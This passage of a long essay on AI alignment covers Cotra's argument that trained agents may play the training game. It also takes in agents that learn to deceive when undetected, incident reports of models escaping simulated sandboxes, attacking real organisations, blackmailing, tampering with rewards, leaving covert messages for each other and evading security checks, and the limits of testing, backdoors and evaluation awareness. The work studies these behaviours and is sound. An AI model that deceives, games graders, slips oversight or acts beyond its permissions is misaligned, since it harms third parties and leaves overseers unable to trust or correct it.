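| Deceive only in the 10 cases that people would miss | +10 |

Training strongly discourages an agent from always deceiving, but an agent that deceives only when it judges it safe can still score higher than an honest one. With these rewards, its judgment has to be right more than half the time. If it loses ten points for being discovered instead of one, it has to be right more than 91% of the time. Heavier penalties therefore help against an agent that is unsure which cases are safe, but not against one that can tell.

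Cotra concludes that honesty can at best match the reward from playing the training game, and only if training contains no case in which the model could see that dishonesty would get more reward. Her claim is about which strategy gets the most reward, and training doesn't always find that strategy. Early in its RL, for example, Song and colleagues' bug-fixing agent often had a working fix but didn't submit it, although submitting it would have received full marks. Cotra is unconvinced by the argument that a model might learn honesty despite its slightly lower reward because honesty is simpler to learn. She thinks it risky to rely on training being imperfect in just the way that suits us.

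After release, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and the rewards come to depend on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. At some point the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of whatever produces it. If Alex wants something other than reward, freedom from human control would probably help it get that too. Developers who catch and penalise an early attempt to take control may only teach Alex to wait until it can succeed.

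Cotra thinks that even a model that really wanted to help people would have had to play the training game, because training would otherwise have pushed it away from that goal. Its behaviour before release would therefore look the same as that of a model with almost any other long-term goal. A falling rate of bad behaviour doesn't show which goal the model has either, because it would result both from successful safety training and from the model learning what the tests look for.

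*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats this kind of failure as a serious concern. It describes how agents exploit faults in their rewards deceptively, learn internal goals that extend beyond their training, and seek power as a means to those goals. In one example of the first, a simulated claw that people were training to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The paper is consistent with what Ngo wrote in 2021, that training data could encourage agents to seek influence and that he was arguing only against aims tied to one particular task.

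### The objection that long tasks give too little feedback

A doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge put the chance that Cotra's method would produce such a capable scientist at about zero. Research involves judging which ideas are good and coming up with new ones, and people find it hard to give useful feedback on either. The rewards are also rare, and an episode could be extremely long. RL from human feedback had worked in narrow settings with short episodes and frequent rewards, and its performance dropped quickly when the feedback became sparse.

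Others replied that sceptics could have made a similar case against language models five years earlier. In some fields, such as mathematics, checking an answer is also much easier than finding it.

The objection was partly right. Developers got around much of the shortage by using automatic graders, which Cotra's method allows. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents can now do the engineering for a research project over six days with little help. But the agents went wrong mainly in judging which ideas to pursue, one of the skills the student had singled out. Newer models may do better.

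If the objection is right about judgement, it gives us more reason to expect Cotra's scenario later than to reject her account of motives. An agent can learn that its grader checks only three files without being a great scientist.

### Which aim does training reach first?

A score contains no information about why an agent did something. If two aims lead to the same actions throughout training, the aim the agent ends up with depends on which is easier for it to learn and which it learns first.

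Ngo expected following instructions to come first, since a model is given instructions from the start and might know nothing about graders. The premise about graders is now weaker, because developers run RL on models that have already read trillions of tokens, including a great deal about machine learning. Cotra noted that even GPT-3 had picked up facts about language models and OpenAI, although it couldn't use them consistently. A modern model knows what a grader is before its first practice task, though this doesn't mean that it aims at rewards.

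Training also usually teaches obedience first, because most agents imitate demonstrations before RL begins, and demonstrations mostly show someone doing what the task asks. But the grader influences the demonstrations too. Song and colleagues kept only the recordings that had passed the tests, so any trick the teacher used to fool the tests would have stayed in the training data.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that later rewards can quickly override earlier good behaviour, which suggests that a head start may not last. Their model had already been through safety training, yet a few rounds of training on simulated users' approval made it lie about bookings. Christiano's account predicts this result, but the experiment is weak evidence of what a large agent would do over a year.

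Cotra doubts that either obedience or reward is clearly the most likely long-term goal. She grants that a drive to be helpful would have earned reward early in training, when the model understood little about its situation. But so would a drive to understand things, a drive to finish quickly, and odd low-level drives that people have no words for. Any of these could become a long-term goal.

Evolution is the usual comparison for training, and people on both sides of the question use it. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans ended up wanting sex, friendship and prestige. Christiano pointed out that many people also want children, even in surroundings their ancestors never knew, and care about what they leave behind long after their deaths. So some of what selection favoured carried over, along with many accidental desires. He thought developers could choose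 training methods more likely to generalise than evolution was.

He found animal breeding a more useful guide, and concluded from it that producing a reliably helpful agent is plausible but difficult. He didn't expect the helpfulness from one round of training to extend without limit. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful long enough to help train a slightly more capable one.

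### From short practice to long plans

An agent could also fail over long periods because it can't plan that far ahead. Christiano thought this was unlikely to protect anyone for long, and gave several ways in which a model trained on 100-day tasks might manage 10,000 days:

- It gathers money and influence today, then tomorrow follows a 99-day plan. Money is useful for almost any later purpose, so it never needs a plan for the whole period.
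- It predicts a short way ahead, then applies the same predictor to its own prediction, over and over.
- It works out from general knowledge which actions are good over 10,000 days, much as a person might.
- It has learned to group minutes into hours and days into weeks, and uses the same procedure to group months into years.

Developers could also lengthen the tasks in stages, from three seconds to thirty, then to five minutes and beyond. Each stage would remove ways of reasoning that work only over short periods.

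He thought most of these methods would carry the agent's existing goal forward. If it pursued good ratings over 100 days, it would pursue something closely related over 10,000. Ngo agreed, but noted that the goals people want agents to have are also closely related to the ones agents pursue over short periods. Over those periods an agent both obeys people and scores highly, and its longer plans could preserve either.

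Repeated prediction is the easiest of these methods to test. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) examines models that learn to forecast physical systems step by step. Models trained over long horizons also predicted well over short ones, but models trained over short horizons did much worse at long forecasts. Longer horizons also make training harder. The paper proves that the training problem becomes exponentially rougher as the horizon grows in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. In systems that settle into a regular cycle, the roughness grows only in proportion to the horizon.

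Short practice might not be enough because errors can compound. If a forecast is wrong by 1% after one day and the error doubles daily, it will be wrong by 64% after a week. If the error grows by one percentage point a day, it will be wrong by only 7%. Companies and software projects are neither chaotic equations nor regular cycles, so we can't infer from the result which case they resemble. The result is evidence against expecting a one-day predictor to work over a year without further training, though Christiano hadn't expected that either.

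### What longer-running agents have changed since 2021

Christiano's prediction that useful work would push developers towards longer tasks looks right. Scale AI sells practice tasks that take more than 500 tool calls, and Cursor's developers expect their agents to work for hours before hearing from a user.

Christiano's logarithmic argument is harder to apply here, because it assumed training that already covers periods of up to a month, and Song and colleagues' episodes stop after 90 minutes. On his scale, the range this training leaves out (90 minutes to two years, a factor of about 12,000) is slightly longer than the range it covers (one second to 90 minutes, a factor of 5,400). Closed laboratories may train on much longer episodes, but they publish little about them.

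Rising scores on long tasks don't close this gap by themselves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's task suite has only about 230 tasks covering lengths from one second to over 20 hours, and none longer than 30 hours. The results are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The lengths are also estimates of how long a person would need. A task that takes a person 20 hours can be graded as soon as the agent finishes, in which case it doesn't test for consequences that arrive next year.

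The same suite gives Ngo's point about long tasks some support, but partly because of how the suite was designed. According to *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, METR tries to make sure that a ten-hour task can't be split into ten one-hour tasks. Many of its longer tasks therefore require specialised knowledge that is hard to look up, and models may also lack a kind of taste that matters more as tasks get longer. If agents fail for these reasons, length itself may not be the cause, and a developer could teach some of the missing knowledge with short exercises.

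It is also uncertain whether the trend towards longer training will continue. As the horizon grows, RL tends to need more special adjustments, the training signal gets weaker, and data becomes scarcer. So the most economical agents might be ones that developers train over fairly short periods and people direct over longer ones. But even a modest advantage for long-horizon agents might lead most companies to use them.

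Ngo's argument about evaluation only works if the evaluation differs a lot from the training, and companies haven't always made sure that it does. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured much the same approval that the update had rewarded. Cursor evaluates Composer partly by whether people keep its edits and complain less, which is close to what Cursor trains it on. In such cases, an agent that seeks good ratings has little new to predict. Ngo also imagined studies that last years, but DeepSeek-AI replaced its model after about nine months.

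METR's study of software maintainers is closer to what he had in mind, because the maintainers judged the work by standards that the tests didn't measure. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Neither of the general aims explains this very well, since an agent that fully followed the spirit of its instructions would have kept to the project's conventions, and so would one that wanted a high rating from whoever read the code. The agents may simply have lacked the skill, but METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems, which suggests that skill wasn't the whole difficulty. The agents may have had no general aim, only habits that had worked in practice tasks.

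## How have agents behaved in conditions their training did not cover?

Anthropic has tested how an agent that learned to cheat on practice tasks behaves in situations outside them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model of the Opus class, the company's larger commercial models, on 80 real training environments that were open to reward hacking. A model had already cheated in some of these environments during an ordinary training run, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

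Anthropic then put the model into simulated scenarios, some based on real incidents from that summer. A second language model wrote the response to every command, so nothing the agent did could reach a real computer. The agent tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including some that belonged to other organisations. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

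The company reran the cybersecurity scenarios with an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and with several of its public models. None of them misbehaved as much. The earlier version's result suggests that the extra training increased the misbehavior. The public models have also had a lot of RL, so the problem probably came from these particular environments rather than from RL in general.

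Ordinary training also includes some faulty environments, though training on them alone is an extreme case. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and checked them. It flagged over 10% for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company's systems could vet them, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

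In February, while training a model called Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned to do this in environments whose instructions did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

### Safety training that covered only conversations

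A model can also misbehave because its safety training left out the kind of work it is doing. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an agent faced a fictional dilemma at a company. In the best-known test, the agent learned from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

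*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, traces most of the problem to a gap in the training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but it didn't carry over well to agents. When the company repeated a small version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

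Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They also argue that faulty rewards did not cause the bad behaviour, partly because behaviour improved during RL. But the RL in that experiment used only environments meant to teach harmless behaviour, so the improvement gives little evidence about the effects of rewards for coding or other skills.

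They then tried several ways to close the gap. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions by Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
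| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Examples that included good reasons for the action worked much better. Conversations in which the model advised a user worked just as well with a fraction of the data, even though the user faced the dilemma instead of the model, and the model had no tools. So safety training in conversations can carry over to agents, but standard conversational safety training mostly had not.

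The result also depended on how the answers in the conversations were written. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra data.

Training on dilemmas close to the test can also make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail afterwards. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those dilemmas. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar dilemmas, so the later models' scores are better evidence than its own.

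Behaviour in the agent scenarios also improved somewhat faster during RL when Kutasov and colleagues mixed in modified versions of existing safety conversations. These versions added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied standing instructions, but the requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Later case studies on Anthropic's research blog describe other agent failures, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

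### Documents about how AI systems behave

If models fall back on the descriptions of AI in their pretraining data, developers could try changing those descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in the material about AI in their pretraining data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

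Each model then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation. Each question had one acceptable option and one harmful one. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Material about AI | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
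| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing examples of bad behaviour, and the benefit carried over to new questions. It also lasted through further training on demonstrations and preferences. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one.

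However, choosing an answer is very different from acting. The models were too weak to work as agents, and Tice and colleagues didn't train them with RL. The documents also didn't prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found this effect in realistic training.

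In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated the test with a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. It used the same collection of documents but added them in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and RL. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, another on the same number about AI behaving badly, and a third had no midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, code and reasoning, including RL, but no safety training.

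On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences. On conversation tests, documents about good and bad behaviour mostly had similar effects, and the versions trained on them did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agent tests, which included impossible coding tasks that can lead a model to cheat, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. The version trained on documents about good behaviour did best on some agent tests and worst on another.

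This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI, and models trained on such documents kept their lead through RL. But Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. Anthropic's documents also described one particular assistant's character, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems in general. Either could explain why the results differ. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may need to come earlier in training.

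### A model that posted in public

By the summer of 2026, companies had evidence from incidents as well as from designed tests. Their agents had gone wrong in training, testing and internal use, though none of the incidents below happened in a product customers were using.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's rules require entrants to submit their work on GitHub, and the model did that instead, after spending an hour finding a way past the limits on its outside access. Earlier models had given up on submitting when they reached those limits.

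The conditions were unusual because the instructions conflicted and the model kept working for much longer than its predecessors. OpenAI's existing tests suited models that stop when something blocks them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model thought GitHub was part of an exercise. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

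In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user it was avoiding the check. Each step could look acceptable by itself, which is why OpenAI began monitoring whole sessions as well as single actions.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. When it trained them to remember instructions, they behaved well for longer. This is fairly good evidence that the original training hadn't covered long sessions well enough.

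### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's incidents began with a false statement in the instructions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could find a piece of secret information hidden on another computer. It told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, they did have access. Three models reached the systems of three real organisations, and each responded differently to signs that its targets were real:

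- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to a database. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing in the simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
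- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Newer models may handle such situations better, since the research model was the newest of the three. But the tests differed, two of the incidents come from a single run each, and the research model had already broken in before it stopped.

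Anthropic's account of the causes changed within a month. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, it also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, which let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a further assessment in September, Anthropic again found two recurring faults, to varying degrees. It has given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

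A separate incident suggests that the false instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its tests. According to Anthropic, the model still took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of behaviour that appeared during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI began training this model and several others with reinforcement learning in May and June. In many of the training environments, agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways to leave each other messages in a shared software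 service and to get online through it.

In July, OpenAI tested the model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards in customers' versions so it could measure the model's full abilities. Agents stuck on their tasks re-created the message board, found a way online and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

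These agents had good evidence that their targets were real. One wrote that they were attacking an outside company, "potentially outside intended scope", but carried on for the sake of the goal. Another hesitated until it read an instruction on the board to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. GRPO may help explain why agents persisted with impossible tasks. An agent that stops and reports such a task gets no credit, while training strongly reinforces a rare attempt that cheats successfully.

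OpenAI is increasing its use of graders that reward an agent for spotting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building environments to train agents to distrust instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

### How long discovery took

| What happened | Earliest known date | When the company understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
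| OpenAI's agents left messages for one another | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days |
| OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude models reached real organisations | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

For the contest entry, OpenAI gives no dates, only that it closed the submission quickly.

A team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem in late May, when it noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't know what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

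Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's investigation began with a security alert three days later. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and found they had already been cancelled.

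Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

The companies already had the evidence in their records. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were run. OpenAI had systems that monitor agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

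### A missing situation, a faulty reward or a learned aim

Almost any failure can be blamed on a situation missing from training, so this explanation is useful only if adding the situation fixes the problem. Doing so largely fixed blackmail by agents, whose safety training in conversations had left them unprepared. Better data improved their behaviour without any change to the rewards for other skills. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions is a similar case, though the company changed other things at the same time.

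Anthropic's test incidents are harder to explain by a situation missing from training. The false instructions clearly contributed, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hold back. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic suspects that faulty training environments were partly responsible. Its experiment with 80 such environments shows that they can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents.

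OpenAI has more direct evidence about the Hugging Face model, from one of the training runs that produced it. During that run, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often, which OpenAI thinks began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together on other tasks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

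A faulty reward would explain this pattern well, but OpenAI had no comparison run without the faulty rewards, and a more capable model might try more of these things anyway. Outside researchers have not checked the training in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research studied the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request.

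A faulty reward may itself have taught the agents an aim, so the two explanations are compatible. The best evidence for a learned aim is how long some agents kept going. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret answer that ExploitGym requires. They had also read that the public version of the grader checks how an agent found the answer, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check, so the extra work gained them nothing. An agent with only a habit of finding secret answers would probably have stopped once it had one, whereas these agents behaved more as though their aim was to pass.

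Other evidence suggests that agents don't have a single fixed aim. Some drifted from their own tasks to help the group, and others refused on ethical grounds. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The model could still be aiming for high scores but have fewer chances to act on that aim, because a customer's request seldom comes with a grader. Habits tied to test-like settings would also produce this drop.

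## How much can training and testing before release rule out?

Before releasing an agent, a developer can run it through thousands of tests and fix whatever goes wrong. If the final round turns up no failures, that puts a fairly loose limit on how often the agent is likely to fail in use.

Suppose the agent passes $n$ independent tests, drawn from the same mix of tasks that users will give it. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

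$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the agent failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

After 100,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.003%. A product that handles 10 million episodes a day could still have anywhere from zero to about 300 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean episodes. At the $0.10 to $7.50 per attempt quoted earlier for training, those episodes would cost between $3 million and $225 million.

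Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the report, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

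An AI company can run thousands of copies of its agent at once, so it can collect clean tests much faster. But the tests may not be independent. If a developer builds 100,000 episodes by running 200 scenarios 500 times each, and the agent gets the same result every time it runs a given scenario, the developer in effect has only 200 tests. The bound on the failure rate is then 1.5%, or 150,000 failures a day. A grader that detects only half of all failures doubles the bound. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again with every new version, and Cursor can release one every five hours.

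### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that tests and real use contain the same mix of situations. When they don't, a developer can correct the bound. Let $T(s)$ be the share of tests that involve situation $s$, $U(s)$ its share of real use, and $f(s)$ the agent's failure rate in that situation. The overall failure rate in use is

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_s U(s) f(s) = \sum_s \frac{U(s)}{T(s)}\, T(s) f(s) \le w\, F_{\text{test}}$$

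where $w$ is the largest value of $U(s)/T(s)$. If no situation is more than $w$ times as common in use as in testing, the agent fails at most $w$ times as often in use.

Suppose colleagues edit the same files as the accounting firm's agent during 1% of its tests but 20% of its real work, and no other situation is as underrepresented. Then $w$ is 20, and the upper bound on its failure rate from 100,000 tests without a failure rises from 0.003% to 0.06%. Across 10 million episodes a day, that allows 6,000 failures instead of 300. Only 1,000 of the tests involved colleagues, so the failure rate in that situation could be as high as 0.3%. Since the situation makes up 20% of real work, it could produce failures in 20% × 0.3% of all episodes, which is the same 0.06%.

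The developer can fix this by testing more episodes with colleagues in them. A situation that never came up in testing is worse, because $T(s)$ is zero and there is no bound. If 0.1% of the 10 million daily episodes involve something the developer never tested, the agent could fail in all 10,000 of them, however well it did elsewhere. It probably won't, since agents often cope with new situations, but the support for that comes from evidence about transfer, not from the number of clean tests.

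To use the formula, someone also has to decide which situations count as the same. "Speeding up a web page" is one situation if the developer groups tasks broadly, but it could be hundreds if the age of the code and the wording of the request matter. Narrower groups make the comparison fairer, but they also increase $w$, and eventually every real request is its own situation, which no test included. So the bound always depends on a judgement about which differences affect the agent's behaviour.

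Testing also covers only failures that the grader can detect. If every test ends before the tax rules change, the duplicated tax logic passes all 100,000 tests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with no failures can still provide information about how likely a model is to fail. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request when tested but have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it on any given try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

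Researchers measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many answers or, with less computation, calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer. Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so they use the ten highest to work out how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases.

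If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the method assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, with the constants $C$ and $k$ fitted to the ten highest values. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, give some reason to expect this pattern. In the following invented example, $-\ln Q$ shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

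| Number of queries | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes a failure about 2% of the time it is tried.

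Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones. The method also gave good forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model may act differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

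A tenfold error is large, but the forecast is still much more useful than a report of no failures. The method has two important limits. First, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments with at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. They expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries, but checking that would be very expensive. Second, they drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, so the experiment had no distribution shift. In real use, users do new things with new models, and people who want harmful answers adapt their requests.

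The forecast also works only if the danger increases smoothly, so that the worst queries in a small sample resemble the worst in a large one. If an agent misbehaves only under one specific condition, and no test query comes close to it, the ten highest probabilities won't reflect the problem.

### Conditions that nobody can stage

Developers can't recreate some conditions in testing. They can give an agent a copy of a bank's software and see whether it sends $10 million to the wrong account, but they can't afford to repeat the test with real money. The copy is a fair test only if the agent can't tell it from the real software. Otherwise, the tests don't cover the cases where a mistake does permanent damage.

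Events after the training date are also hard to simulate in tests. A model whose training text ends in January may be in use the following year, after elections, new laws and new software that tests before release could not have included. Developers can invent news stories, but an agent may find them implausible. It may also doubt real information, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the year on its computers' clocks to be a sign that it was in a simulation.

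The clearest example, which Christiano has used, involves prime factors. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product is extremely hard. Anyone can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3,233, and a computer can find those factors at once, but nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen 617-digit number in a reasonable time. An agent could behave well until someone shows it the factors of such a number. The agent could check them instantly, but its developers couldn't find them, so they couldn't run the test that would expose it. Someone with a better computer might be able to find the factors years later.

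Cryptographers have proved a stronger result about deliberately planted backdoors. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approve or reject) and hide a backdoor in it. Their method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

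Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the altered and original models differ, however many they try, unless they break the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, even someone who can read all the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

So no testing budget is large enough to rule out every hidden condition, which is a practical worry for a customer who buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. But neither example gives us a reason to think that ordinary training produces agents that respond to such conditions. In the theorem, someone designs the backdoor. In Christiano's example, the factors never appear during training, so no reward could teach an agent to watch for them specifically.

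A more general habit could have a similar effect, though. An agent that behaves well only while it thinks someone might correct it would treat many things as evidence that nobody can. A factored number might be one, but most would be much more ordinary, such as a customer's real files or the absence of a grader.

### Tests that look like tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It creates a coverage problem because looking like a test is a feature of a situation. If an agent can tell every test from real work, no test includes a situation the agent takes for real work, so the coverage bound doesn't limit how it behaves in those situations.

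Researchers began measuring this closely in 2025. That September, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* announced a joint study of *scheming* with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness, or a model's awareness of being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

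The most detailed newer measurements are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which uses three measures to compare GPT-5.2's behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with its behaviour in ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation was a test. One monitor checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for good behaviour, and another checked for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone would oversee or score the work.

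| Measure | Real use | Tests of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 99.99% to 100% |
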